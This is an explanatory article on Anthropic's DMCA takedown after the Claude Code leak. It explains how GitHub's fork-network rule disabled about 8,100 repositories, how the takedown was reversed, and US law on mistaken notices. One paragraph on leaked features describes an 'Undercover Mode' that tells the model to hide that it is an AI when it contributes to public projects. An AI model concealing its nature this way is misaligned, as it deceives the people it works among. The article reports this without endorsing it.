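# Anthropic's DMCA takedowns of leaked Claude Code copies on GitHub

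## The leak, and how copies spread on GitHub

On March 31, 2026, the AI company Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its command-line tool for writing and editing software with its Claude models. Within hours, developers had copied the code to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing software projects. The same day, Anthropic formally asked GitHub to remove the copies by sending a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 US law that sets the rules for online copyright takedowns. GitHub applied the notice to about 8,100 repositories (projects with their files and history), although many contained none of the leaked code. Within a day, Anthropic narrowed the request to one repository and 96 forks (users' copies of a repository on GitHub), according to a PC Mag report reproduced in APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns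 to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. Those 97 repositories stayed offline, and GitHub could restore the others.

### The release of version 2.1.88

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through channels including npm, a public registry from which developers download and update JavaScript and TypeScript packages. A company that wants to keep its source code private normally runs it through a bundler before publishing. The bundler merges the source files, shortens the names in them and removes the comments. The resulting code works the same way but is very hard to read, which makes bugs difficult to trace. To help with debugging, the bundler can also produce a source map, a file that links the compressed code back to the readable original. Companies that want to keep their source code private use source maps internally and leave them out of the published package.

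Version 2.1.88 of the Claude Code package contained a 59.8-megabyte source map. Accounts differ on how the map exposed the code. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026), a paper on automated checks for such mistakes, describes a map that held the complete original text in one of its fields. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reports that the file instead contained the address of a zip archive on Anthropic's cloud storage, and that the code was in the archive. Both are probably right. NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source*, relying on reporting by The Register, describes the text inside the map and a second copy in the archive, which people could get without downloading the package. The leak exposed about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of TypeScript.

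Chaofan Shou, a security researcher and an intern at the blockchain startup Solayer Labs, made the discovery public. VentureBeat (2026) reports that Shou had posted it on X with a direct download link by 4:23 a.m. New York time on March 31. DeepLearning.AI's article *Inside Claude Code* dates the release to March 30. The difference may be due to time zones, since 4:23 a.m. in New York was 1:23 a.m. in California. Bloomberg reporters Ghaffary and Anderson write in *Anthropic accidentally exposes system behind Claude Code* that the post drew more than 30 million views.

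Shortly after the post, a complete snapshot of the code appeared in a public GitHub repository whose owner labelled it research and teaching material, according to heise's *Claude Code unintentionally open source* (2026). Other uploads followed. The later takedown centered on nirholas/claude-code (GitHub addresses give the owner's user name, then the project's), which PiunikaWeb (2026) calls the original leaked repository. The repository heise saw was apparently a different one, because it later held a Python rewrite of the program, so there was apparently more than one early source of copies. Meanwhile, Anthropic removed version 2.1.88 from npm and replaced it with a package that had no source map. This stopped new downloads of the code from npm but did not affect the copies on GitHub.

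It is fairly clear, in outline, how the file got into the package. When a developer publishes to npm, the publishing tool includes every file in the project that the developer has not excluded. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) points out that one line in a settings file would have kept source maps out, and that npm offers a trial run that lists what a package will contain. Xie says a known bug in Bun, the software that Anthropic uses to build and run Claude Code, also contributed. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, rejected this in a reply quoted by AkitaOnRails (2026), explaining that the bug affects a development server for web pages, which Claude Code does not use.

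The explanation that deserves most weight comes from Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and whose team ran the release. Cherny wrote on X that a manual deploy step should have been better automated, and blamed the process rather than any single employee (ITPro, *‘There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated’*). Roy Paz, a security researcher at LayerX Security, suspected that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Fortune's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic denied this, and that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

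### What the code contained

Claude Code combines a language model that runs on Anthropic's servers with a program that runs on the user's computer. The program adds instructions and background to the user's request and sends everything to the model. When the model's answer calls for an action, such as opening a file or running a command, the program checks that the action is allowed, carries it out and returns the result to the model. The leak exposed this program, which developers call a harness. The leaked package did not contain the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds, so nobody could run Claude itself from the leaked files.

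Anthropic called the incident "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and told reporters that the leak had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Xie mentions that the source map included addresses of internal databases. The files therefore held more than program logic, but this is consistent with Anthropic's statement because an address doesn't give access to a database without a password.

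Most of the code implements an AI agent. InfoQ lists roughly 40 tools that the model can call, each with its own permission check, a component of about 46,000 lines that handles communication with the model, and a system for running several agents in parallel. The leak also included the system prompts, which are the standing instructions that the program sends to the model before the user's input. Developers who read the files were particularly interested in how the program handles memory over long sessions. VentureBeat describes a short index that the program always keeps in the model's context, with the details in separate files loaded when needed. The instructions tell the model to treat these notes as hints and check them against the project's actual code.

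Other parts of the code were for unreleased products, which the programmers had hidden behind feature flags, switches that keep a finished function turned off. One of them, KAIROS, lets Claude Code keep working in the background and tidy up its memory while the user is away. Another, ULTRAPLAN, appears to send long planning tasks to Anthropic's servers, and a third, BUDDY, is a virtual pet. An "Undercover Mode" instructs the model not to mention Anthropic's internal code names or the fact that it is an AI when it contributes to public software projects. The code also included performance figures for Capybara, the code name of a model in development. Its eighth version had a false-claim rate of 29 to 30 percent, compared with 16.7 percent for its fourth.

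It is debatable how much of this was new to a determined competitor. Anyone could already download the compressed program from npm, and outside developers had partly reverse-engineered it. One commenter quoted by InfoQ argued that people who really wanted the code already had it, and that the relevant prompts were in the program as plain text. That seems right for the prompts, but it is less convincing for what bundling removes: the original names, the division into modules, and the comments, where Anthropic's programmers had apparently noted Capybara's error rates. According to Axios, the real novelty was the roadmap of what Anthropic was about to build. Security firms were worried about attacks. One of them, Straiker, warned that attackers could now study how data moves through Claude Code and craft malicious input that survives a long session.

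### Repositories, forks and fork networks

A repository holds a project's files and the record of every change to them. Anyone can read the files in a public repository, but only the owner and people the owner has authorized can change them. To correct a mistake in somebody else's project, a developer therefore makes a fork, which is a copy under the developer's own account, and changes that copy. The developer can then send the owner a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the original. This is the usual way to contribute to open-source software. A fork can also be the starting point for the developer's own project, as Jenkins (2026) notes in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, citing GitHub's documentation. Many people also fork a repository just to keep a copy and never work on it.

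A fork stays linked to the repository it came from, which GitHub calls its parent. Users can also fork a fork, and a repository and all the forks descended from it make up a fork network. Membership in a network shows where a repository came from but little about what it contains now. One fork may be identical to its parent while another has had two years of separate development under a different license. Even so, GitHub's system used to disable every repository in a network automatically once GitHub disabled one of them, according to *A Better DMCA Process*, GitHub's post announcing a change of policy.

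The leaked code could spread on GitHub with or without such links. Forking nirholas/claude-code created a copy that appeared in that repository's network, where Anthropic's lawyers could find it. But if a user downloaded the archive through Shou's post and uploaded it as a new project, GitHub recorded no tie to any other repository, so people could find the copy only by searching for it.

### The takedown procedure in outline

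A site like GitHub cannot check every upload in advance, and under ordinary copyright law it could be liable for what its users post. GitHub's *Guide to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* notes that a single infringement claim can bring statutory damages of up to $150,000. The DMCA therefore offers hosts a safe harbor, which protects them from liability if they follow the law's takedown rules.

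GitHub expects copyright owners to investigate before they request a takedown. The owner should confirm that it owns the work, that no license covers the copy, and that the copy is not fair use, the US doctrine that permits some uses without permission, such as small extracts or teaching. The owner then sends a notice that identifies the work and the infringing material. GitHub checks whether the notice meets the DMCA's formal requirements and leaves the parties to settle whether the claim is valid.

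GitHub can't block individual files, so if a copyright owner's takedown notice covers only some of a repository's files, GitHub gives the user about one business day to remove them. If the notice covers the entire repository, GitHub disables it without that delay. It doesn't disable forks unless the notice covers them too.

A user who thinks the removal was a mistake can send GitHub a counter notice, which GitHub passes on to the copyright owner. GitHub then restores the repository unless the copyright owner sues and sends it a copy of the complaint within 10 to 14 days. GitHub also publishes the notices and counter notices it receives, with personal details redacted, so outsiders could read what Anthropic had asked for and what it later withdrew.

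GitHub accepts DMCA notices only for copyright complaints and has other channels for complaints about things like sensitive data. Anthropic objected to the leak at least partly because competitors could now read its plans and methods. To use the DMCA, it had to make the narrower claim that the repositories copied a work whose copyright it held.

### Anthropic's own public repository

Anthropic also runs an official, public Claude Code repository on GitHub, which never held the leaked source. The company uses it for documentation, bug reports, and add-ons and examples that users can adapt. People fork it for ordinary reasons. For example, a developer known as Theo, of the site t3.gg, had forked it to propose an edit to a skill, a set of written instructions that Claude can load for a particular kind of task. PiunikaWeb reports that Theo's fork contained no leaked code and that GitHub disabled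 it along with the rest.

Many of the 8,100 repositories were forks of this kind, so the figure doesn't measure how far the leaked code had spread, though several accounts treat it as if it does. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* repeats a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had secured the removal of more than 8,000 "copies and adaptations" of the code. Jenkins recognizes that many of the forks were legitimate, but reports the number of repositories as the number of notices. Anthropic sent one notice, and the number of repositories affected depended on how GitHub handled the fork network named in the notice.

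## How one notice disabled 8,100 repositories

### What Anthropic asked GitHub to remove

GitHub received Anthropic's notice late on Tuesday, March 31, the day of the leak. The notice individually listed nirholas/claude-code and nearly 100 of its forks, according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*, a digest of Ars Technica's reporting. Later accounts put the number of listed forks at 96, so GitHub would have disabled 97 repositories if it had acted on the list alone.

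GitHub disabled far more repositories because Anthropic made two claims in the same notice. According to PiunikaWeb, the company's intellectual property counsel stated that the entire repository infringed. Anthropic also claimed that most of the forks infringed to the same extent as their parent.

The claim that the entire repository infringed sped up the takedown, because GitHub could skip the one business day's warning it gives users when a complaint concerns only certain files. That warning would have mattered most to people whose forks contained none of the leaked code, since they could have said so before losing access.

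GitHub disabled the whole fork network that included nirholas/claude-code because of the claim about the forks. It reported that it had processed the notice against an "entire network of 8.1K repositories", as quoted by APH Networks. GitHub rounded the number, so the exact count could be between about 8,050 and 8,150. Roughly 8,000 of those repositories were not on Anthropic's list.

### GitHub's rule on forks

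Under a policy change GitHub announced in 2014, copyright owners must investigate a repository's forks and name each one they believe infringes. If an owner names only some, GitHub splits up the network of forks and leaves the others online.

GitHub explains in its current guide that a fork's owner may have changed the code substantially, hold it under a different license, or be making fair use of it. Its complaint form has a separate question about forks, which states that the sender must identify each infringing fork.

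This works well enough for a project with ten forks, but badly for one that people are copying every minute. New forks appear before the lawyer has finished the list, and nobody can inspect thousands of them in an afternoon. GitHub therefore makes two exceptions.

One exception is for a repository that users are actively forking. If the copyright owner names every fork that exists when it sends the notice, GitHub also disables any forks users add before it processes the notice, because it considers them likely to contain the same material as their parent.

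The other exception, which GitHub applied to Anthropic's notice, is for networks of more than 100 repositories. GitHub considers these difficult to review in full, and it may disable the entire network if the notice includes a specific sentence declaring the sender's belief, based on a representative number of forks, that "all or most" of the forks infringe as much as the parent does. Senders sign their notices under penalty of perjury, and the guide specifies that this applies to the sentence about forks too.

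The exception is sensible because without it, anyone could keep a pirated program online by forking it faster than the owner could report the forks. But the guide doesn't give a minimum number of forks to review or explain how to choose them. "Most" can mean little more than half, so a sender could truthfully sign the sentence for a network of 8,100 repositories in which about 4,000 were lawful. GitHub also applies the threshold of 100 to the whole network, even if the sender has reviewed only forks of the repository it is reporting.

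Normally, a lawful fork stays online unless a copyright owner names it in a takedown notice. Under the exception, GitHub disables the whole network, and the lawful fork's owner has to get it restored, for example by sending a counter notice, or wait for the copyright owner to admit a mistake.

### Why the notice reached lawful forks

The exception is fairly safe when a network consists of one infringing project and its copies. If somebody uploads a stolen program to GitHub as a new repository, every fork in the network descends from that upload and starts out with the stolen code. A lawyer who opens twenty forks and finds the code in all of them has good reason to expect it in the rest.

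The repository that Anthropic named was "part of a fork network connected to our own public Claude Code repo", according to an Anthropic spokesperson quoted in TechCrunch's *Anthropic took down thousands of GitHub repos*. The simplest way this could happen is for a user to fork Anthropic's public repository and then add the leaked files. GitHub records a fork's origin when the user creates it and keeps that link even if the user later replaces all the contents.

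The network therefore had Anthropic's public repository near the top. Thousands of the repositories in it existed because their owners wanted the documentation or had planned to suggest a correction. nirholas/claude-code and its forks were a small part of the network. Anthropic's sworn statement was probably true of that part, where people had forked a repository that was attracting attention because of the leaked code, but it was false for the network as a whole.

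The lawyers could have discovered this quickly by sampling the whole network, but not by sampling the branch, however carefully they examined it. If the 97 named repositories were the only ones with leaked code, they made up 1.2 percent of the network, and a random sample of ten repositories would have included none of them almost nine times out of ten. Even if the true share was ten times higher, most of the repositories in a typical sample would have been clean. Checking dates would also have helped, because a fork last updated before March 31 could not contain code that leaked on that day.

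The notice listed nirholas/claude-code and 96 of its forks. These 97 repositories are just under the size at which GitHub considers disabling a whole network. If the leaked code had been in a new, unconnected repository with the same 96 forks, the exception for large networks would not have applied, and GitHub would have disabled only the listed repositories and perhaps a few forks that users had just created. The link to Anthropic's public repository pushed the network over the threshold and brought in the lawful forks that GitHub then disabled.

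GitHub's policy puts most of the responsibility for catching such a mistake on the sender. GitHub asks copyright owners to consult an attorney before they complain about a project, and Anthropic swore to the sentence about the forks. Anthropic also owned the public repository, and GitHub displays the name of a fork's parent on the fork's page. The developer Robert McLaws blamed Anthropic, telling the company that "your lawyers don't know how to read a repo", according to the newsletter Natural 20.

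Still, GitHub could have caught the error with very little work. It knew that the network had some 8,100 members, that Anthropic had listed fewer than 100 of them, and could see that Anthropic's own public repository was in the same network. GitHub's guide says only that it "may consider" disabling a large network, so GitHub was free to ask Anthropic what it meant. Briefly reports that Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic later attributed the takedowns to "a communication mistake". That could mean a misunderstanding between Anthropic and GitHub, or one between Anthropic's lawyers and its engineers, who would have known how the public repository worked.

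### The two notices of March 2025

Anthropic had used the same sentence before, without comparable trouble, in a March 10, 2025 complaint to GitHub about two repositories. The complaint followed a February 2025 leak that showed, among other things, how Claude Code connected to Anthropic's internal systems (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic withdrew the exposed version and took the public code down, but developers already had copies.

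The larger case concerned dnakov/claude-code. In the notice, which GitHub (2025) published with its own note at the top, Anthropic said the original work was posted in Anthropic's public repository. It listed 189 forks under the sentence about a representative number. GitHub applied the exception for large networks and disabled 438 repositories, including 248 that Anthropic had not named.

The other case concerned mandeep511/OpenAGI, a modified version of the program. Its developer described it as a coding assistant built from TypeScript code extracted from the official Claude Code package, with the login requirement removed. According to the developer, users needed only an API key, a code that gives a program paid access to Anthropic's models. In its notice, also published by GitHub (2025), Anthropic stated that its public repository had contained additional files when first created, and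 that the files in OpenAGI were copies from that original version. Anthropic listed 11 forks under the same sentence, and GitHub disabled a network of 15 repositories.

| Date of notice | Repository named | Forks listed | Repositories disabled | GitHub's reason for going beyond the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 10, 2025 | dnakov/claude-code | 189 | 438 | More than 100 repositories, and the sworn sentence |
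| March 10, 2025 | mandeep511/OpenAGI | 11 | 15 | Active forking, with all known forks named |
| March 31, 2026 | nirholas/claude-code | 96 | About 8,100, later cut to 97 | More than 100 repositories, and the sworn sentence |

The sworn sentence made no difference in the OpenAGI case. The network was far too small for the exception for large networks, so GitHub relied on the exception for actively forked repositories. GitHub has added a standard note to such notices since March 2021. Anthropic's notice didn't list three of the network's repositories, probably because users forked the project after Anthropic had drawn up its list.

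Whether the 2025 takedowns also hit lawful forks depends on whether those networks were separate from the network of Anthropic's public repository. OpenAGI's network almost certainly was separate. It had 15 repositories, and Anthropic named 12 of them as infringing. That leaves only three others, and the public repository of a new Anthropic product would have had many more forks than that. OpenAGI's network also cannot have included dnakov/claude-code, since Anthropic listed 189 forks of that repository alone.

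The dnakov/claude-code network was probably separate from the public repository's, and Anthropic's sentence about it was probably true, but the numbers are less conclusive here because the 248 unnamed repositories could include forks of the public one. Some evidence suggests they did not. Anthropic had listed 43 percent of the forks in the network, compared with 1.2 percent in 2026, so its list was at least a large part of what GitHub disabled. Several of the listed forks had names such as claude-code-from-dnakov, claude-code-extract and claude-code--reversed, which fit a project that people knew as extracted code. Neither PiunikaWeb nor TechCrunch mentions complaints from 2025 like those of 2026, though a mistake that affected about a hundred people might have attracted little notice.

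This history may explain why the lawyers used the sentence again. The wording is GitHub's own, and a year earlier it had let Anthropic remove hundreds of copies without listing each one. Anthropic had also revised and resubmitted both 2025 notices after GitHub's staff asked for changes. A lawyer preparing a notice on the evening of March 31, as copies multiplied, had an obvious model to follow. The one thing that had changed was the origin of the named repository, which GitHub's form has no question about.

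### The reversal on April 1

Owners of the forks began complaining once GitHub's emails reached them. Danila Poyarkov wrote on X that he had received a takedown for simply forking Anthropic's public repository. Daniel San received a similar email about a fork that contained only skills, examples and documentation. Theo, the developer whose fork contained an edit to a skill, also complained. PiunikaWeb quoted a reply to these posts that compared the experience to "getting a parking ticket for using a public sidewalk".

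Others were angrier. McLaws said he would send GitHub a counter notice. Gergely Orosz, who writes a technology industry newsletter, called the takedowns an abuse of the DMCA and argued that it is illegal to file a notice against something that infringes no copyright. But whether such a notice is illegal depends partly on what the sender knew.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, answered the complaints on X. "This was not intentional, we've been working with GitHub to fix it," he wrote, adding that things should now be better. Anthropic had meanwhile sent GitHub a partial retraction, asking it to limit the takedown to the addresses on the original list and reinstate everything else.

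The published times show how quickly this happened:

- **Late Tuesday, March 31:** GitHub received Anthropic's notice.
- **Wednesday morning, April 1:** The takedown of more than 8,000 repositories had taken effect, according to The Wall Street Journal.
- **Wednesday, 6:39 p.m. in New York:** An archived copy shows that TechCrunch had by then published its story on the reversal, in which Anthropic's spokesperson said that GitHub had restored the affected forks.

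The complaints, Cherny's reply, the retraction and the restoration therefore all happened on the night of March 31 and the following day. PiunikaWeb added Cherny's reply to its article on April 2, after he had already posted it. Jenkins also says Anthropic narrowed the takedown within hours.

For the owners of lawful forks, the retraction was much faster than a counter notice, which takes 10 to 14 days. It also let GitHub restore thousands of forks at once, including those whose owners had not complained or perhaps not even noticed. The result was roughly what GitHub's ordinary rule would have produced on Tuesday night if Anthropic had sent its list of forks without the sentence about all or most of them.

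Accounts differ slightly on what stayed offline. The spokesperson told TechCrunch that Anthropic had retracted the notice "for everything except the one repo we named". Taken literally, this means GitHub also restored the 96 listed forks. But the same article reports that Anthropic limited the takedown to one repository and 96 forks, and APH Networks gives the same numbers. Briefly's report, which draws on Ars Technica, describes a request to keep the takedown in force for the 96 listed addresses.

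The larger figure is much more likely to be right. Anthropic had no reason to release forks that it had singled out as copies of the leaked code, and three accounts agree on them. The spokesperson's phrase probably reflects GitHub's form. In the published notices from 2025, the sender names the offending repository under one question and lists its forks under another. In that sense, Anthropic had named one repository and listed 96 forks of it.

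### What the figure of 8,100 measures

In *Anthropic Races to Contain Leak of Code Behind Claude AI Agent*, published in The Wall Street Journal on April 1, Schechner (2026) wrote that Anthropic had removed more than 8,000 "copies and adaptations" of the leaked code. By early afternoon that day, Slashdot readers were discussing the claim under the headline *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026). The claim was already circulating by the time GitHub restored the forks.

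The number came from GitHub's note, which gives it as the size of a fork network. Schechner's description would be accurate only if nearly every repository in that network had held the leaked code or something made from it. The complaints show that many did not, and Anthropic conceded this by withdrawing its claim against all but 97 (1.2 percent) of the repositories GitHub disabled.

The 97 repositories on Anthropic's list, 1.2 percent of the network, are a reasonable minimum for the number that held leaked code. The true number is unknown because Anthropic decided which repositories to release by checking them against the list, a quick check that didn't require anyone to open them. Users may have forked nirholas/claude-code after the lawyers finished the list. Somebody with an old fork of the public repository could also have added the leaked files to it, as the owner of nirholas/claude-code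 apparently did. GitHub would have restored any such fork along with the lawful ones.

The word "adaptations" is also doubtful. Some forks may have contained altered versions of the leaked program, but the adaptations that got the most attention that week were rewrites in other programming languages, and PiunikaWeb reported on April 1 that these were still online. Uploading a rewrite as a new project starts a separate network, which a takedown of the old one doesn't affect. The same is true of plain copies that people uploaded from the downloaded archive, some of which survived. The 8,100 figure therefore includes thousands of repositories unrelated to the leak and omits an unknown number of related ones.

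Anthropic did not send 8,100 notices, which is the other common mistake. That would have meant sending, in one evening, about three times the 2,661 takedown notices that GitHub processed in all of 2025, according to GitHub statistics reported in TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*.

Even when a network contains no lawful repositories, the number of repositories is a poor measure of how many people use a program. On November 24, 2026, GitHub published a notice from the game publisher Take-Two against an unofficial project for running *Grand Theft Auto VI* on PCs, and disabled the project's network of 3,007 repositories under the same exception. GeekRadar's *Why one GTA VI takedown on GitHub covered 3,007 repositories* (2026) points out that a user who forks a project without changing a line adds one to the count but doesn't make the software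 any more capable. Somebody who reads or downloads the code without forking it adds nothing to the count. Take-Two directed its complaint at the project from which the other repositories descended, so the count roughly matched the number of copies of that project. The Claude Code figure can't be read as even a rough count of copies of the leaked code, because most of the network may have consisted of copies of something else.

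The figure is, however, a useful measure of disruption. Van der Sar's *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub* reports that GitHub's takedowns affected 47,228 repositories in 2025, or about 18 per notice. Anthropic's single notice disabled about as many repositories as 450 average notices. An August 2025 notice had been larger, covering 9,225 repositories.

Both were much smaller than the case that prompted Van der Sar's article. In November 2026 a firm acting for WeMod, which sells software for modifying video games, complained about four files in Wand-Enhancer, a tool that unlocks the paid features of WeMod's app for free. The firm added that it believed all or most of the forks infringed too. Wand-Enhancer's developer had told users to build their own copies of the tool in forks, so the network had grown to about 102,000 repositories, and GitHub processed the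 notice against all of them. This time it first gave the owners of some or all of the affected repositories a chance to make changes, as its procedure provides for complaints about particular files. GitHub gave the same two grounds for the takedown as in Anthropic's case, that the network had more than 100 repositories and that the sender had alleged infringement in all or most of the forks.

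## What protects lawful code from a mistaken notice

### Getting a disabled fork back

A developer who found a lawful fork disabled on April 1 could ask Anthropic to withdraw its claim or send GitHub a counter notice.

It is simpler to ask the sender to retract the notice. If the sender agrees and tells GitHub, GitHub can put the repository back at once. But the sender doesn't have to agree, or even answer. In *Leszczynski v. Kitchen Cube*, which Tushnet (2025) discusses in *sending DMCA notices about uncopyrightable work might be willful blindness, or not*, the court found nothing in the statute that requires a sender to retract a notice after learning that the work has no copyright protection. GitHub can also restore code on its own initiative if new information shows that a notice was invalid when the sender submitted it, which GitHub's *2016 Transparency Report* calls a reversal.

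A counter notice doesn't depend on the sender's goodwill, but it requires more of the developer, who may have forked the repository only to fix a typo in the documentation. Under the takedown rules in section 512 of *Title 17* of the U.S. Code, the developer must swear under penalty of perjury to a good-faith belief that the host removed the material because of a mistake or misidentification. The developer must also supply a name, address and telephone number, and agree in advance to the jurisdiction of a US federal court. For users outside the United States, GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* specifies the court district in Northern California where GitHub is located. GitHub may pass all of these details to the sender.

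A developer could easily have stated the legal ground for a counter notice, since the fork held files from Anthropic's public repository and none of the leaked ones. GitHub's guides give a wait of 10 to 14 days, which are business days under the statute, so a developer who sent a valid counter notice on April 1 could have expected the fork back between April 15 and April 21, unless Anthropic sued first. Anthropic would have been very unlikely to sue people for copying files it had published for them to copy, so the forks would almost certainly have come back.

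The waiting period gives the sender time to go to court, so it has no purpose once the sender withdraws the claim. That is why Anthropic's retraction could take effect within hours.

A small error in a counter notice can make the wait longer. In June 2007, YouTube removed Stephanie Lenz's 29-second home video of her children dancing to a Prince song, after a notice from the music publisher Universal. Lenz sent a counter notice two days after YouTube told her of the removal, but Universal objected that it lacked the proper oath. She found a lawyer and sent another on June 27. YouTube restored the video in mid-July, about six weeks after taking it down, according to the Ninth Circuit's 2015 ruling in her later lawsuit, *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp.*

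Few GitHub users contest a takedown. TorrentFreak's *GitHub: DMCA Repo Shutdowns Up 31% in 2022* reports that GitHub processed 36 valid counter notices, seven retractions and one reversal that year, and heard of no lawsuit over a takedown. For 2024, TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 31,151 GitHub Projects Last Year* counts 41 contested or retracted notices out of more than 2,000. Those challenges and retractions kept 103 repositories online. The numbers may be low because most notices are correct, or because most people give up. Anthropic's retraction restored nearly 80 times as many repositories as all the challenges and retractions of 2024.

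### Whether the notice was illegal

Gergely Orosz called such a takedown "neither OK, nor legal", according to PiunikaWeb. Whether he is right about the law depends mainly on section 512(f), which imposes liability on anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing. Both the user and the host can sue for the resulting damages, including legal costs.

A developer would have difficulty proving that Anthropic made a false claim "knowingly", but the rest looks easy to prove. Anthropic's claim about the forks was false for the network as a whole, and it was material because GitHub relied on it. The harm was small, a day or less without a repository, but in Lenz's case the court allowed a claim for nominal damages, a token sum for a harm that is hard to price.

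Lenz sued Universal under this section. A Universal employee who checked YouTube daily for Prince's songs had put the video on a list of more than 200 videos because the song was its focus. Universal's guidelines did not mention fair use. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice, because the law authorizes fair use. But it also held that the owner needs only an honest belief that the use is unauthorized, and that a court may not replace that belief with its own view. The court followed its 2004 decision in *Rossi v. Motion Picture Association of America*, under which a sender who makes an unknowing mistake is not liable "even if the copyright owner acted unreasonably".

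The court amended the opinion in March 2016. According to WilmerHale's *"Dancing Baby" Decision Affects DMCA Notice-and-Takedown Provision* (2016), the court kept the duty to consider fair use but deleted its statement that failing to do so is enough to raise a question for trial about the sender's good faith.

The standard for honest belief matters much more for the Claude Code forks than the duty to consider fair use, because their owners needed no fair use defense to copy a repository that Anthropic had opened to the public. Anthropic's lawyers knew that the public repository existed, because the company had mentioned it in its March 2025 notices. A developer would have to show that the lawyers also knew it belonged to the network they were reporting, or that they were willfully blind, meaning they thought this highly likely and chose not to look. Nothing made public so far points to either.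 Failing to read the parent's name on a fork's page is careless, but under *Rossi* carelessness alone does not make the sender of a notice liable.

Another possible challenge concerns the sentence that GitHub supplies for large networks, which states that the sender has reviewed a representative number of forks. If the lawyers had opened none, they would have known that this was untrue. It is less clear whether section 512(f) covers such a falsehood. In a partial dissent in Lenz's case, Judge Milan Smith argued that the section prohibits false statements that a work infringes, but not false statements about how carefully the sender checked. In any event, Anthropic listed 96 forks by name, so it would be surprising if nobody had opened any.

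An August 2026 ruling shows how little checking can be enough before sending a notice. Channel 781, a volunteer news group in Waltham, Massachusetts, had posted clips of city meetings recorded by the local public access station. The station sent YouTube three notices against 15 of the videos, and YouTube temporarily disabled the group's whole channel days before a local election. The station's employee had read an email about fair use, watched a YouTube video on the subject and spared the clips he thought might qualify. The federal court found this sufficient, although it accepted that his analysis may have been deficient. In *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next*, the law professor Eric Goldman treats the case as typical of a kind of claim that nearly always fails. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that represented Channel 781, plans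 to appeal and argues that a sender's belief should have to be reasonable as well as sincere. Under that test, a developer with a disabled Claude Code fork would have a real case, because the mistake was so easy to find.

Perjury is an even weaker basis for Orosz's charge. The statute requires the sender to state that the notice is accurate, but the penalty of perjury applies only to the claim that the sender is authorized to act for the copyright owner. Anthropic's counsel clearly had that authority. GitHub uses a broader oath that covers the accuracy of the whole notice, but even if a prosecutor could rely on that wording, perjury requires an intentional lie. Goldman (2025), in *Copyright Takedown Notices May Be Affecting Your Washing Machine Options*, says nobody has ever been prosecuted for perjury for falsely claiming ownership in a notice, which is the statement the statutory oath covers.

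Orosz was probably wrong about the law, at least on the evidence now public. A notice against lawful code is illegal only if the sender knows that the claim is false, so Boris Cherny's reply that the takedowns were "not intentional" is a legal defense as well as an apology. The quick reversal is a weaker defense, because the sender's knowledge at the time of sending is what counts, but it kept the damage small and suggests that Anthropic never wanted those forks offline. If *Leszczynski* is right, Anthropic did not have to retract at all. This helps Anthropic legally but is rather worrying for developers, since the forks restored on April 1 came back because the company cooperated. Their owners also had well-known developers complaining on their behalf, which the owner of a single obscure repository would not have.

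### Why GitHub removes first

After receiving a valid notice, GitHub could face far more liability for leaving infringing code online than for taking lawful code down. A host must remove the material "expeditiously" to keep its safe harbor. If it removes lawful code by mistake but in good faith, section 512(g) protects it from the user's claims, as long as it tells the user and follows the statute's rules for any counter notice. As Goldman (2026) notes in *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?*, a host that ignores the counter notice loses that protection but has no legal duty to restore the code.

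The safe harbor may not have required GitHub to disable 8,000 forks that Anthropic had not listed. A notice must identify the infringing material and give the host enough information to find it. A statement that "all or most" of a network infringes doesn't identify which repositories do. GitHub could reasonably have argued that removing the 97 listed repositories was enough.

On March 25, 2026, six days before Anthropic's notice, the Supreme Court reduced the risk to hosts in *Cox v. Sony*. Record labels and music publishers had argued that the internet provider Cox was liable for continuing to serve customers it knew were pirating music. The Court disagreed, and the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a company is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intends that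 infringement. A copyright owner can prove this only by showing that the company encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it. Sony objected that this would leave the safe harbor with no purpose. The Court answered that the DMCA "merely creates new defenses from liability" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*), so losing the safe harbor does not make a host liable.

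The Supreme Court's ruling for Cox weakened GitHub's incentive to comply with doubtful notices but didn't remove it. GitHub's service is plainly not tailored to infringement, so it can now refuse such a notice with less fear of liability. But GitHub stores and displays the files, whereas Cox only carried its customers' traffic, and the safe harbor also covers kinds of copyright claim that the ruling didn't address. In *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, Perkins Coie expects most providers to keep following the DMCA's rules because complying is a small burden compared with the risk of being sued. According to Caselaw Logger's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority had left little of the incentive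 that the safe harbor was meant to create. That somewhat overstates the ruling's effect on a site such as GitHub.

GitHub had backed Cox, warning that a stricter rule could force platforms to "over-remove content based on flawed notices", and called the decision a landmark victory. It then processed Anthropic's notice under the same policy as before. TorrentFreak expects the ruling to give GitHub more freedom to side with developers without fundamentally changing how it handles takedowns. The large takedowns since March fit that prediction.

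### A few notices do most of the damage

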